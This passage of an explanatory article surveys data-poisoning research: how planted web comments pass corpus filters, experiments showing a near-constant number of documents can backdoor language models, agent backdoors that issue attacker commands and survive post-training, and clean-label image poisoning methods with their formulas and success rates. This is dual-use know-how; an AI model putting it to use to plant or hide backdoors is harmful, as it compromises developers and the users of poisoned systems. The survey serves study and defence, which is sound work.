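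The third probability depends heavily on the pipeline, and Graf and colleagues used only one. Zhang and colleagues rebuilt the pipelines behind three other public corpora and ran raw Common Crawl pages through them. The C4 pipeline kept 15.3% of the pages, FineWeb's 8.7% and DCLM's 0.2%. With these figures in place of 5.5%, and the other two probabilities unchanged, the estimate would be 0.37%, 0.21% or 0.005%. The differences were even larger for text that an online service fills with deliberate errors to mislead AI crawlers. C4's filters kept 50.8% of these texts, FineWeb's 13.0% and DCLM's 0.1%.

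The choice of extractor also affects which pages pass the filters. In *Beyond a Single Extractor*, Li, Gardner and colleagues (2026) extracted the same pages with three tools and then applied identical filters. Only 39% of the pages that passed with at least one tool passed with more than one.

Zhang and colleagues found some evidence that simulations of this kind match real corpora. They knew of 36 pages of machine-generated nonsense, built to trap crawlers, in two Common Crawl snapshots that FineWeb had used. Their rebuilt pipeline kept about 3% of such pages, so they expected roughly one in the published corpus, and they found one. Commercial developers do not publish their crawls or filters, so outsiders cannot run the same check on their corpora.

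### Treating comments differently from articles

Graf and colleagues propose three changes to curation. The first is comment-aware extraction, in which the developer removes comments before filtering or filters them separately from the article. Resiliparse already has a setting for whether comment sections count as main content, and Trafilatura, the extractor that FineWeb uses, has a similar option.

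Removing all comments would also throw away a lot of useful writing, such as answers on help forums, and some developers are trying to keep comments instead. In *AICC*, Ma, Qiu and colleagues (2025) trained a small language model to find the main content of a page. The annotators for their benchmark counted user comments and discussion threads as main content because people wrote them. On forums and question-and-answer pages, the new extractor scored 0.77 for agreement with the annotators, against 0.58 for Trafilatura. An extractor that does better by this standard also lets more planted comments through. Filtering comments separately from articles looks like the better choice, since it keeps the good answers and stops a poor comment from passing the filter because the article above it is good.

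The second proposal is provenance-aware filtering, which gives less weight to pages where anyone can post without an account. The developer has to mark these pages before extracting their text, because the plain text doesn't show whether the page had a comment form. Only 3.4% of pages are affected, so the developer would lose little data, though the loss would mainly affect blogs and other small sites. The method does not protect against attackers who have accounts or run their own websites.

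The third is to compare copies of a page from successive crawls and treat newly added comments as riskier. Nearly all new comments are harmless, so a developer can only use this to decide which comments to check more closely. It also doesn't work the first time a page is crawled, because there is no earlier copy to compare.

Websites could do more than any of these filters. WordPress accounts for nearly four fifths of the pages with open forms. If all its sites required an account to comment, the share of open pages would drop from 3.4% to about 0.7%, and the estimate from 0.13% to about 0.03%. Limiting how fast people can post and detecting repetitive comments would also help. Site owners already want less spam, but they gain nothing directly from protecting someone else's model.

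### Languages with little text online

The 0.13% figure applies only to English, because the *Olmo 3* filters discard everything else. Graf and colleagues expect developers of models for less common languages to be more exposed. If a corpus has a billion pages in a language, a thousand planted pages are one in a million, but if it has only a million pages, they are one in a thousand. In the experiment with brands, a higher share of poison generally produced a larger shift in the base models. Developers who have little text are also less able to filter it strictly. Nobody has yet run HALFLIFE on such a language, so the size of the difference is unknown.

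Developers who publish their training data make these weak points easier to find. *Can Open Be Too Open?* (2026) argues that an attacker can search open data for languages with little coverage, both in the pretraining data and in the examples used for safety training. Keeping the data secret offers limited protection, because researchers have extracted training text from closed models just by querying them.

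## How many poisoned documents a language model needs

The figure of 250 poisoned documents comes from an October 2025 experiment by the UK AI Security Institute, the AI company Anthropic and several academic partners. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues asked whether an attacker needs to poison a certain share of the training data or a certain number of documents. An attacker who needs a certain share must plant more documents whenever the developer adds clean ones. But if a certain number is enough, extra clean documents give little protection, and a larger crawl offers more places to plant the poisoned ones.

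### The earlier assumption of a fixed share

Researchers had usually set the amount of poisoned data as a percentage of the training data. *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* trained models of about 600 million to 7 billion parameters, and in most runs 0.1% of the tokens were poisoned. Every model trained on the same 100 billion tokens, so 0.1% always meant 100 million poisoned tokens. The experiment therefore could not separate the effect of the percentage from the effect of the number of poisoned tokens.

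Developers train larger models on more text. A common rule, called Chinchilla-optimal training, is to use about 20 tokens per parameter, or 260 billion tokens for a model with 13 billion parameters. An attacker who needed to poison 0.1% of that would have to supply 260 million tokens, or about 155,000 documents at the average length of the poisons in the 2025 experiment.

The 2024 team also tested smaller amounts of poisoned data with its simplest attack, a backdoor that makes the model produce gibberish. The attack clearly worked when at least 0.001% of the training data, or one million tokens, was poisoned.

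### Training 72 models

Souly and colleagues also used a gibberish backdoor, in which the model is meant to write normally until the trigger appears in its input and then produce random tokens. Researchers can test for this as soon as pretraining ends, whereas a behaviour such as writing insecure code shows up reliably only after fine-tuning.

The researchers trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters on 20 tokens per parameter. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and twice that amount of data. For each of these eight combinations of model size and data amount, they scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the data. They used three random seeds for each setup, which gives 72 models.

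To measure success, they had each model continue 300 clean excerpts, with and without the trigger, and compared the perplexity of the results. Perplexity measures how unpredictable a text is. For a text of n tokens, where p_i is the probability of token i given the tokens before it, it is

exp(−(1/n) × Σ log p_i)

A perplexity of 200 means the tokens were, on average, as hard to predict as a random pick from 200 equally likely ones. The researchers counted an attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50, the point at which the text was noticeably worse.

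With 250 poisoned documents, the increase exceeded 200 at every model size, while the attack failed at every size with 100. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which is 0.0035% of the training tokens for the 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for the 13-billion-parameter model. The attack worked on the largest model even though it had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

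The number was not exactly constant and, if anything, was slightly lower for larger models. Graphs published by Anthropic show that the backdoor began to appear after about 100 to 125 poisoned documents in the 7-billion- and 13-billion-parameter models, but only after 150 to 250 in the 600-million-parameter model. With 250 poisoned documents, the smallest model also ended with the weakest effect, an increase of about 240, compared with 400 or more for the others.

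### Density, order and further clean training

Pretraining is expensive, so Souly and colleagues tested other factors by resuming training from saved checkpoints of Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters. This time the trigger made the model switch from English to German. They varied the poisoning rate between 0.1% and 5% of the training examples, and the attack success rate again depended on the number of poisoned examples the model had trained on.

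The density of poisoned documents within a batch had a small effect. Training updates the model's parameters once per batch, and when a batch held many poisoned documents, the attack needed more of them in total. The researchers hypothesize that the model needs a certain number of updates on poisoned data, so putting many poisoned documents in one batch wastes some of them. An attacker's pages would rarely share a batch because they would be scattered over a large crawl.

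To test whether earlier clean training protects a model, researchers trained Pythia on batches of only poisoned documents, starting from points a quarter of the way, halfway and nearly all the way through its original training. Four batches were enough to poison the model each time. They used the same learning rate, which sets the size of each update, in all three cases.

Further training on clean data weakened the backdoor. Its success rate declined slowly over at least 1,700 steps, at a speed that depended on how the poisoned data had been mixed in. The researchers compared only three mixtures and drew no conclusion about which makes a backdoor last longest.

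They then repeated the comparison in fine-tuning. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, to refuse harmful requests unless the trigger was present. Raising the size of the dataset from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference. An automated search for a formula that fits the results gave

success rate ≈ 0.86 × n^(−0.86^β)

where n is the size of the dataset and β the number of poisons. By this formula, a success rate of 80% takes about 30 poisons among 1,000 examples and about 34 among 100,000. Other formulas would fit nearly as well, so it should not be used far outside that range.

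GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older OpenAI model, similarly learned to switch to German more than 80% of the time with 50 to 90 poisoned examples, whether the dataset had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. The learning rate mattered much more than the amount of clean data, since lowering it raised the number of poisoned examples needed from 20 to 90. The order of the examples also mattered. Fine-tuning Llama on 100,000 clean examples after all the poisoned ones brought the success rate close to zero.

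### Why the count may matter more than the share

Nobody has established the reason, but one plausible explanation is that clean text does not contradict this kind of poison. An arbitrary trigger phrase almost never occurs in ordinary documents, so hardly any of them train the model to continue normally after it. Training on documents without the phrase may still slowly weaken the association. If this explanation is right, the result may not hold for claims that the rest of the corpus discusses. Graf and colleagues planted brand preferences without a trigger, and a higher share of poisoned documents generally produced a larger shift in the base models.

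Souly and colleagues suggest that larger models learn from fewer examples, which could offset the dilution of poisoned documents in their larger corpora. Pretraining runs in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) indicate that sensitivity to poison depends on how far training has progressed as well as on model size, so a single constant number of documents is at best an approximation.

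Later work on fine-tuning supports the view that the number of poisoned examples matters, but found a higher threshold for a harder behaviour. In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) ran 161 fine-tuning experiments on a 4-billion-parameter model that carries out tasks by running commands. The backdoor made the model add a hidden harmful action to its normal work. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples succeeded, and success became common from about 1,000. Success showed no steady trend when runs were grouped by the poisoned share of the data. However, the runs used only 795 to 3,181 clean examples, so they tested dilution over a much narrower range than the hundredfold one in the Llama experiment.

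Clean data also helped the attacker. When clean examples were at least as numerous as poisons, 31 of the 36 successfully poisoned models misbehaved on at most 2% of inputs without the trigger. When poisons were in the majority, only 7 of 27 did, and a model that misbehaves without its trigger is easy to catch. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found cases in which a small set of poisons failed to produce a backdoor by itself but produced a reliable one when mixed with clean examples of the same task and format. A few poisons may leave it unclear which feature of the input goes with the bad behaviour, and the clean examples can make it clear that the feature is the trigger. Adding clean data is therefore an unreliable defence, and a reviewer who judges examples one at a time may underestimate their combined effect.

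### A harmful action that survives later training

The 72 models had only been through pretraining. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (October 2026), Hu, Hu and colleagues tested a more dangerous behaviour than gibberish, and did so through the whole training process. They pretrained models of three sizes on 100 billion tokens of web text, then turned each into an agent that carries out requests by running commands on a computer. Only the pretraining data was poisoned. The later stages, called post-training, consisted of instruction tuning, preference training on pairs of better and worse answers, and reinforcement learning on command-line tasks.

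The attack succeeded if the finished agent issued a command that would let the attacker run programs on the user's machine. The researchers gave each agent about 1,000 requests containing the trigger and let it try each one 32 times. The table shows the results when poisons made up 0.1% of the pretraining tokens.

| Parameters | Success per attempt | Success within 32 attempts | Range over three runs, within 32 attempts |
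|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 0.7% | 13.1% | 0.5–30.6% |
| 1.7 billion | 10.9% | 51.9% | 24.4–83.5% |
| 4 billion | 50.9% | 92.7% | 87.9–96.7% |

Hu and colleagues emphasise the chance of at least one success in 32 attempts because an agent in use may encounter the trigger many times, and the attacker needs only one success. If each attempt by the 1.7-billion-parameter model had an independent 10.9% chance of success, 32 attempts would almost always include one. The actual figure was 51.9%, so the successes were concentrated in some of the requests and some of the training runs.

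These results are for the more effective of two kinds of trigger and the more effective of two kinds of document. On the 4-billion-parameter model, the attack succeeded on 10.5% of requests with the other trigger and 3.2% with the other kind of document. All the poisoned models scored about as well as clean ones on standard tests. Without the trigger, they issued the harmful command in at most 0.06% of attempts after post-training.

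A rate of 0.1% is 100 million tokens, far more than the 250-document attack used. The lowest rate that Hu and colleagues report for their main 4-billion setup, 0.0005%, is 500,000 tokens, close to the 420,000 in the gibberish experiment. The gibberish attack worked at every model size with roughly this many tokens. But in one training run with the weaker trigger, Hu and colleagues' agent issued the harmful command in only about 0.07% of single attempts, and within 32 attempts on only 1.4% of requests.

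The 500,000 tokens were spread over 2,500 short documents of about 200 tokens each. When Hu and colleagues used only 250 of them, the attack never succeeded in any model they tested. But those 250 documents held about 50,000 tokens, an eighth of what Souly and colleagues had used, so the amount of poisoned text in 250 documents can vary widely.

The agent experiments do not settle whether a constant number of poisoned documents is enough to cause harmful actions. With 50,000 poisoned documents and the weaker trigger, the success rate within 32 attempts was 0.6% for the smallest model, 20.8% for the middle one and 0.8% for the largest. The three models were trained on corpora of different sizes. Each figure comes from a single run, and results vary too much between runs to show a trend.

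### What post-training removes

In several experiments, clean post-training removed a backdoor when the training covered the behaviour the backdoor changed. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned their poisoned Pythia model to answer German questions in English, and the switch to German almost disappeared. About 100 such examples reduced the rate of switching to below 30% in GPT-3.5 Turbo. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026), preference training on harmless answers deactivated a backdoor that made the model comply with harmful requests. The 2024 experiments fit this pattern. Attacks that made models produce gibberish, repeat the user's prompt or express planted beliefs all outlasted instruction tuning and preference training, but a backdoor meant to bypass safety training did not.

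Post-training in the agent experiment taught the models to run useful commands and give safe answers, but it had almost no effect on the backdoor. In the 4-billion-parameter model, the backdoor's success rate within 32 attempts was 92.0% after instruction tuning and 92.7% at the end of post-training. A developer who does not know which behaviour an attacker has planted cannot choose training examples to correct it.

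This tendency has exceptions. In *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (2026), researchers planted a backdoor in coding agents and then fine-tuned them on 5,000 clean records of software work. The backdoor's success rate fell from 100% to between 40% and 49%, and reinforcement learning afterwards did not lower it further. Souly and colleagues also cite a 2024 study by Hubinger and colleagues, in which backdoors fine-tuned into a Claude model persisted through safety training, especially in larger models.

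The evidence on whether poisoning persists more in larger models is conflicting. In Graf and colleagues' experiment, instruction tuning removed a larger share of the planted brand preference from the two largest models than from the smallest, but in the agent experiment the larger models kept more of the backdoor. The two teams studied different behaviours in models of mostly different sizes. The type of poison may matter, because post-training data can touch on a general preference in many ways but is unlikely to contain a particular trigger. No experiment has yet compared the two kinds of poison in the same models.

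### How far the result carries over to current systems

*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) argues that a backdoor that makes a 13-billion-parameter model output gibberish does not prove that 250 documents could make a frontier model steal data. Anthropic's own account describes the behaviours as "low-stakes" and leaves open whether the pattern holds for larger models or more harmful behaviour.

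The agent experiment partly addresses this objection by showing that pretraining poison alone can lead to a harmful action in a finished agent. However, it does not support the figure of 250. Together with the 750-example threshold in *SilentCall*, it suggests that harder behaviours need more poison.

The available results give no sign that larger models are safer from backdoors, but the experiments stop at 13 billion parameters for gibberish and 4 billion for harmful commands. Frontier models are far larger. Many are also trained further on selected high-quality text after the main pretraining, and Hu and colleagues note that the effect of this phase on poison is unknown. *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* suggests that developers could find out by planting harmless backdoors in their own large training runs, at several rates, and checking which survive.

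Both teams also placed their poisons directly in the training data. A real attacker has to get them into that data, and in Graf and colleagues' simulation most planted comments did not make it in. Anthropic argues that getting poisons in is the attacker's main difficulty, and that the exact number of documents matters less. Someone who could guarantee that one web page was included could make that page longer.

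Filtering is harder for developers when an attack needs only a small, fixed number of poisoned documents. If 5,000 poisoned documents enter a crawl and a filter removes 95% of them, 250 remain. Hu and colleagues therefore recommend checking an agent's actions as well as its training data, for example by running it in an isolated environment, limiting its permissions and asking a person to confirm risky commands. Pallakonda and colleagues built a monitor that inspects each command before it runs. In their test, it caught every harmful command, though these were all the same, and wrongly flagged 1.73% of legitimate ones.

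### Poisons that never show the behaviour

In all these attacks, the poisoned documents contain or describe the behaviour the attacker wants, so a developer who knew what to look for could search for it. Bouaziz, Usunier and colleagues (2025), in *Winter Soldier*, used indirect poisoning to make models learn secret responses to secret prompts, although neither the prompts nor the responses appeared in the training data. They calculated the poisons so that training on them would change the model's parameters in much the same direction as training on those prompts and responses.

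The researchers designed these poisons as a defense, so that the owner of a dataset could add them before publishing it and later query a model for the secret response to check whether its developer had used the data. They tested models with 135 million, 360 million and 1.4 billion parameters, and poisons made up less than 0.005% of the training tokens. If the largest model had not been trained on the dataset, the probability of its matching the secret response as well as it did would have been below 10⁻⁵⁵. Larger models were more sensitive to these poisons too.

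The method is still a weak attack. The attacker must know the developer's tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. Bouaziz and colleagues assumed the attacker also knows the model's architecture, though poisons made for one size of model worked on others. The poisons read as jumbled words, and an off-the-shelf quality classifier rated all of them as low quality. The researchers also inserted each poison many times, and deduplication would remove the extra copies. They did not test whether the secrets survive post-training.

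## Correctly labelled images that change one prediction

Calculated poison images can look normal, unlike poisons calculated for a language model, which read as jumbled words. *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (Shafahi, Huang and colleagues, 2018) used clean-label images to make a classifier mislabel one chosen image. The 2025 survey *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* lists this method as the first attack that works through feature space.

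### Feature collision

The attacker starts with two pictures: the attacked image t, such as a photograph of a fox, and an ordinary picture b from the target class, such as a cat. The poison is the picture x that minimises

‖φ(x) − φ(t)‖² + β‖x − b‖²

As before, φ(x) is the feature vector of x. The first term is small when the poison is close to the fox in feature space, and the second is small when the poison's pixels are close to those of the original cat. The number β balances the two terms, and a higher β gives a more natural-looking cat that is further from the fox in feature space.

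An example with two features, u and v, shows why a correctly labelled cat can make the model misclassify a fox. Suppose the features stay fixed, and training draws the straight line that leaves the widest gap between the classes. The training set has cats at (0, 0) and (0, 2) and foxes at (4, 0) and (4, 2), so the line is u = 2. The attacked fox, which is not in the training set, is at (3.2, 3), on the fox side of the line.

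The attacker now adds one altered cat at (3, 3). The old line would put this cat among the foxes, so training has to find a new one. The line with the widest gap is now

u − v = 1

The poison has turned the line by 45 degrees. All five training pictures are on the correct side of it, with u − v at most 0 for the cats and at least 2 for the foxes. For the attacked fox, u − v is 0.2, so the model classifies it as a cat.

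### One poison or fifty

Shafahi and colleagues first tested the attack on the case where a developer retrains only the last layer of a public network. They trained Google's image network InceptionV3 in this way to tell dogs from fish, using 900 photographs of each. They then attacked 1,099 test images one at a time, using a single poison image for each, and every attack succeeded. An attack from 2017 had succeeded 57% of the time on the same task. The poisoned models typically gave the wrong answer with more than 99% confidence, but their overall accuracy fell by only 0.2 percentage points on average, from 99.5%. The poison rotated the boundary between the classes by 23 degrees on average.

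The perfect score depends on the size of the training set. The last layer had 2,048 weights and was trained on only 1,801 examples, so it could fit every example exactly, including the poison. Shafahi and colleagues note that a developer with more data would not generally be so easy to attack.

They then let all the layers change, using a smaller network and CIFAR-10, a standard set of 50,000 tiny training images in ten classes such as frogs, ships and planes. The network had already learned these classes, and they trained it further with the poison included. A single poison failed because the network adjusted its earlier layers until the poison's features again resembled those of its own class, so the boundary hardly moved. In the example above, training would move the altered cat back towards the other cats and leave the line where it was.

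To prevent this, the researchers blended a faint copy of the attacked image, at up to 30% opacity, into each picture before altering it. They also made about 50 poisons, each from a different picture. This made it harder for training to find features that separated the attacked image from all the poisons, so the network put it in the same class as the poisons. With 50 poisons, about 60% of attacks made the model classify a bird as a dog. Attacks that used poisoned frog images to get planes misclassified succeeded 53% of the time, or 70% when the researchers chose the planes that the model classified with the least confidence.

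Fifty poisons are 0.1% of CIFAR-10 and 1% of the target class, but the watermark makes the attack easier to spot. Shafahi and colleagues concede that some of the poisoned frogs do not look clean, although a reviewer who doesn't know which plane to look for might miss its outline. In the case they examined in detail, the attack failed without the watermark.

### Surrounding the attacked image

A poison that is close to the attacked image in one network's feature space may be far from it in another's. *Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets* (Zhu, Huang et al., 2019) therefore proposes surrounding the attacked image with several poisons instead of placing each one as close to it as possible.

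Their convex polytope attack relies on the fact that a linear classifier that gives several points the same label must also give that label to every point between them. In the two-feature example, the attacked fox is midway between poisons at (2.2, 3.5) and (4.2, 2.5). Any straight line that puts both poisons on the cat side also puts the fox there, even though each poison is more than 1 unit from it. With more poisons, the target can be anywhere in the convex polytope that has the poisons as its corners.

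Since the developer's network is unknown, the attacker trains m substitute networks and looks for k poisons that surround the attacked image in all of them. The poisons x_j minimise

½ Σ_i ‖φ_i(t) − Σ_j c_ij φ_i(x_j)‖² / ‖φ_i(t)‖²

where φ_i gives the features in substitute network i. The weights c_ij cannot be negative and must add up to 1 in each network, so the inner sum is always a point inside the polytope. The attacker also caps the change to each pixel value. Dividing by ‖φ_i(t)‖² stops networks with large feature values from dominating the total.

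Zhu and colleagues tried to make networks classify a frog as a ship by including five altered ship images among 500 fine-tuning images. When only the last layer could be retrained, the attack succeeded about half the time or more against most of the eight networks they tested. Two of the eight had designs that the attacker had not used. The feature collision attack never succeeded more than 50% of the time. When every layer could change, Zhu and colleagues' attack almost always failed until they also surrounded the frog with the altered ships in the features of several earlier layers.

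This method has a weakness. Once the attacked image is just inside the polytope, the formula gives no reason to move it further in, and a slightly different network may place it outside. Aghakhani, Meng and colleagues (2020), in *Bullseye Polytope*, fixed every weight at 1/k, which pulls the attacked image towards the centre:

½ Σ_i ‖φ_i(t) − (1/k) Σ_j φ_i(x_j)‖² / ‖φ_i(t)‖²

This raised the success rate by an average of 26.75 percentage points over the convex polytope attack, with five poisons among 500 images and all layers retrained. It also ran 12 times faster because it no longer had to search for the weights.

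Aghakhani and colleagues also tested how much the attacker needs to know about the training data. In their main experiments, the substitute networks and the developer's network were trained on the same images. When they instead trained the substitutes and the developer's network on separate CIFAR-10 images, both polytope attacks succeeded only 20–25% of the time, even with just the last layer retrained.

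A real attacker may not know which photograph the model will classify. Aghakhani and colleagues therefore aimed the poisons at the average features of five photographs of a car from different angles. With only the last layer retrained, the attack worked on 49.56% of photographs from other angles, over 16 percentage points more than when they aimed at one photograph.

### Training from scratch

Training from scratch leaves the attacker no fixed features to aim at. Huang, Geiping and colleagues (2020), in *MetaPoison*, returned to the underlying problem, which has one optimisation inside another. The attacker looks for poisons P that minimise

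L(t, y; θ*(P)), where θ*(P) = the θ that minimises L_train(C ∪ P; θ)

The inner problem is the developer's ordinary training, which finds parameters θ that fit the clean data C and the poisons together. In the outer problem, the attacker adjusts the poisons to minimize L(t, y; θ), which measures how far the trained model is from giving the attacked image t the attacker's label y. To solve this exactly, the attacker would have to follow an entire training run for every small adjustment to a pixel.

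MetaPoison takes a partly trained network, trains it for only two more steps with the poisons included, and measures the outer loss. It then changes the poisons in the direction that reduces this loss. To avoid poisons that work on only one network, it averages over 24 networks at different stages of training and regularly restarts them from new random values.

With 1% of CIFAR-10 poisoned, MetaPoison succeeded in 40–90% of attempts against networks trained from scratch, depending on the network and the classes, while feature collision never succeeded. Huang and colleagues also repeated the earlier fine-tuning experiment and achieved 100% success with about 25 poisons and no watermark. These poisons were not near the attacked image in feature space, which may help them get past a nearest-neighbour filter.

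They also poisoned Google's Cloud AutoML, a commercial service that trains a model on a customer's data without revealing the model's design. With 0.5% of the images poisoned, the attack worked more than 15% of the time. They made the poisoned images using a different network, so an attacker wouldn't need to know the design of Google's model.

MetaPoison is slow on large datasets. Geiping, Fowl and colleagues (2020), in *Witches' Brew*, found a cheaper method called gradient matching. Training repeatedly adjusts a model's parameters according to a gradient, which gives the direction in which the loss rises fastest. An attacker who could add the fox with the label "cat" would produce a gradient that teaches the model this mistake. Gradient matching instead alters real cats so that their combined gradient points in the same direction. The attacker minimises

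1 − (g_t · g_p) / (‖g_t‖ ‖g_p‖)

where g_t is the gradient for the attacked image with the wrong label, and g_p is the sum of the gradients for the poisons with their correct labels. The fraction is the cosine of the angle between the two, so the result is 0 when they point in exactly the same direction. If they stay aligned during training, each step that helps the model learn the poisons also moves it towards the wrong answer.

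Geiping and colleagues tested this attack on ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs in 1,000 classes. They altered 0.05% of the images, changing each pixel value by at most 8 on a scale of 0 to 255. A ResNet-18, a common image network, trained from scratch on this data misclassified the target image 80% of the time. Making the poisoned images took less than four hours on one graphics processor, while they estimated that MetaPoison would need more than 500 days.

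All the poisons came from the target class, which makes up about 0.1% of ImageNet, so the attacker altered about half of that class.

The method also has to work when developers use data augmentation, randomly cropping and mirroring images during training. On CIFAR-10, gradient matching always succeeded without augmentation but only 32.5% of the time with it. When the attacker applied similar random changes while making the poisons, the rate rose to 91.25%. Differential privacy, which adds noise during training to limit the influence of any single example, did work as a defence. However, reducing the attack's success rate below 15% lowered the model's accuracy by more than 20 percentage points.

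### How much depends on the setting

These success rates are hard to compare because each team chose its own networks, classes, training methods and pixel limits. In *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?* (2020), Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues recreated the original experiments and then changed one condition at a time, with 100 trials for each result.

| Condition | Feature collision | Convex polytope |
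|---|---|---|
| Close to the original experiment | 92% | 88% |
| Standard optimiser and data augmentation | 51% | 12% |
| ResNet-18 as the developer's network | 4% | 88% (already used) |
| Pixel changes of at most 8 out of 255 | 7% | 80% |
| Network pretrained on a different dataset | 16% | 100% |
| Network design unknown to the attacker | 4% | 16% |
| Attacked image mirrored | 7% | 40% |

The 12% figure appears as 19% elsewhere in the paper. Feature collision failed almost completely under several ordinary conditions. The mirrored image matters for attacks in the physical world because a camera rarely takes exactly the photograph the attacker planned for. The original experiments had also allowed large pixel changes, and some of the "clean" poisons were so distorted that a person could not recognise the cat.

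Schwarzschild and colleagues then varied the size of the training set while keeping 1% of it poisoned.

| Training images | Poisons | Feature collision | Convex polytope |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 5 | 46% | 100% |
| 5,000 | 50 | 63% | 88% |
| 20,000 | 200 | 76% | 76% |
| 50,000 | 500 | 78% | 26% |

The convex polytope attack appears far better than feature collision with 500 training images but far worse with 50,000, so neither the share nor the number of poisons is enough to predict success. Differences in training setup may explain the opposite trends. In the convex polytope test, training could change only the last layer, whose roughly 5,000 weights were enough to fit 500 images exactly but not necessarily 50,000. In the feature-collision test, training could change every layer, and Shafahi and colleagues had already found that more poisons help in that case.

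To compare attacks more fairly, Schwarzschild and colleagues built a benchmark that fixes the images and limits the change to each pixel to 8. It also includes TinyImageNet, which has 100,000 training images in 200 classes. In the "known" and "unknown" columns, developers retrain only the last layer of a network, which the attacker has in the first case but not the second.

| Attack | CIFAR-10, known | CIFAR-10, unknown | CIFAR-10, from scratch | TinyImageNet, known | TinyImageNet, unknown | TinyImageNet, from scratch |
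|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature collision | 22% | 7% | 1.3% | 49% | 2% | 4% |
| Convex polytope | 33% | 7% | 0.7% | 14% | 1% | 0% |
| Bullseye polytope | 85% | 8.5% | 2.3% | 100% | 10.5% | 44% |
| Gradient matching | not tested | not tested | 26% | not tested | not tested | 32% |

The online leaderboard that Schwarzschild and colleagues maintain shows a success rate of 32% instead of 2% for feature collision against an unknown TinyImageNet network. Apart from that result, no attack succeeded more than 10.5% of the time against an unknown network. The test is hard on the attacker, who could use only one substitute network, whereas Zhu and colleagues had used 18 and allowed pixel changes three times as large. Geiping and colleagues later made poisons with six networks of three designs, which raised gradient matching's average success rate to 40.67% for networks trained from scratch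 on CIFAR-10.

The bullseye attack was designed for fine-tuning, so its 44% success rate on TinyImageNet models trained from scratch is surprising, especially since it reached only 2.3% on CIFAR-10 in the same setting. The size of the target class may be part of the reason for the difference. The attacker could alter 500 images in the CIFAR-10 test, or 10% of a class, and 250 in the TinyImageNet test, or half of a class.

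Even 10% of a class is a lot for one website to supply. Schwarzschild and colleagues searched Google Images for each of the ten CIFAR-10 class names and found that the largest single source supplied between 5 and 14 of the first 100 results. An attacker who buys several expired domains might control more.

### Later tests

*SAGE* (Han, Atefi and colleagues, October 2026), a study of a method for removing poisons, reran three of the attacks using the benchmark's procedure. The table shows their success rates before any defence, with 500 poisons among the 50,000 CIFAR-10 images, at each of three limits on pixel changes.

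| Attack | Training | Limit of 8 | Limit of 16 | Limit of 22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature collision | last layer, known network | 15% | 25% | 35% |
| Bullseye polytope | last layer, known network | 100% | 100% | 95% |
| Gradient matching | from scratch, known design | 75% | 95% | 100% |

The two fine-tuning attacks rank in the same order as in the 2020 benchmark. Gradient matching did much better than the 45% it scored there against the same type of network. Each new figure comes from only 20 trials, so the 75% is uncertain by roughly ten points either way. None of these tests covers an attacker who doesn't know the developer's network design, the case in which the attacks had been weakest.

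Success rates can also vary widely between images, which an average doesn't show. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?*, used gradient matching on 100 CIFAR-10 test images of planes. They tried to get each plane misclassified as each of the other nine classes and repeated every attack on eight newly trained models, with 1% of the training set poisoned. The average success rate was 78.94%, but 58.67% of the attacks worked every time and 17.44% worked less than 40% of the time.

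Xu and colleagues found that they could partly predict these differences without running an attack. They trained 100 clean models and checked after each of 40 passes through the data whether the model classified a given image correctly. The share of correct answers is

EPA = (1/MN) Σ_m Σ_n [1 if model m is right after pass n, otherwise 0]

with M = 100 models and N = 40 passes. EPA stands for ergodic prediction accuracy. An image with a low score probably lies near a boundary, so a small change to the model is enough to move it across. For some target classes, attacks on the images with the highest scores succeeded only 47.28% of the time, compared with 93.83% for images with low scores. This agrees with the 2018 finding that planes the model was unsure about were easier to attack.

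The target class also matters, since the same image can be much easier to move into one class than another. To estimate this difficulty, Xu and colleagues measured how large a single training step towards the wrong label must be before a clean model gives that label. The calculation needs only the finished model, not its training data.

An attacker who is free to choose the target image could use these measures to pick an easy one, so an average over random images may understate the danger. An attacker who needs one particular image misclassified may find it much harder than average. A developer could use the same measures to find its most exposed images and protect them first, but only if it has those images before the attack.

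## A supplier who controls only one class

Attackers targeting a single image usually trained substitute networks on pictures of every class to make their poisons. A third-party supplier may not have pictures of every class. For example, a face-recognition developer may ask people for photographs of themselves, and a botanist may supply pictures of a plant that grows in only one region. *Wicked Oddities* (Nguyen, Ngoc-Hieu and colleagues, 2024) studies a supplier who holds the examples of one class and knows nothing about the other classes, the network or the training. The supplier's examples are all correctly labeled because they all show that class.

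A supplier who controls only one class may want to plant a backdoor in the model. For example, someone who supplies only cat pictures might add a trigger to a few of them, hoping that the model will classify any picture with the trigger as a cat.

### Why the trigger is hard to learn

When a fox picture has the trigger and the wrong label "cat", only the trigger can explain the label. When a correctly labeled cat picture has the same trigger, the ears and whiskers already explain the label, so the trigger adds little.

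A single training step shows the difference. With the usual training method, a picture x labelled "cat" changes the final layer's weights for "cat" by

η(1 − p)φ(x)

where η is the learning rate and p is the probability that the model currently gives to "cat". Suppose one of the features in φ(x) responds to the trigger. After some training, p might be 0.98 for a cat with the trigger but only 0.02 for a mislabelled fox with it. The fox then strengthens the link between the trigger and "cat" 49 times as much as the cat does.

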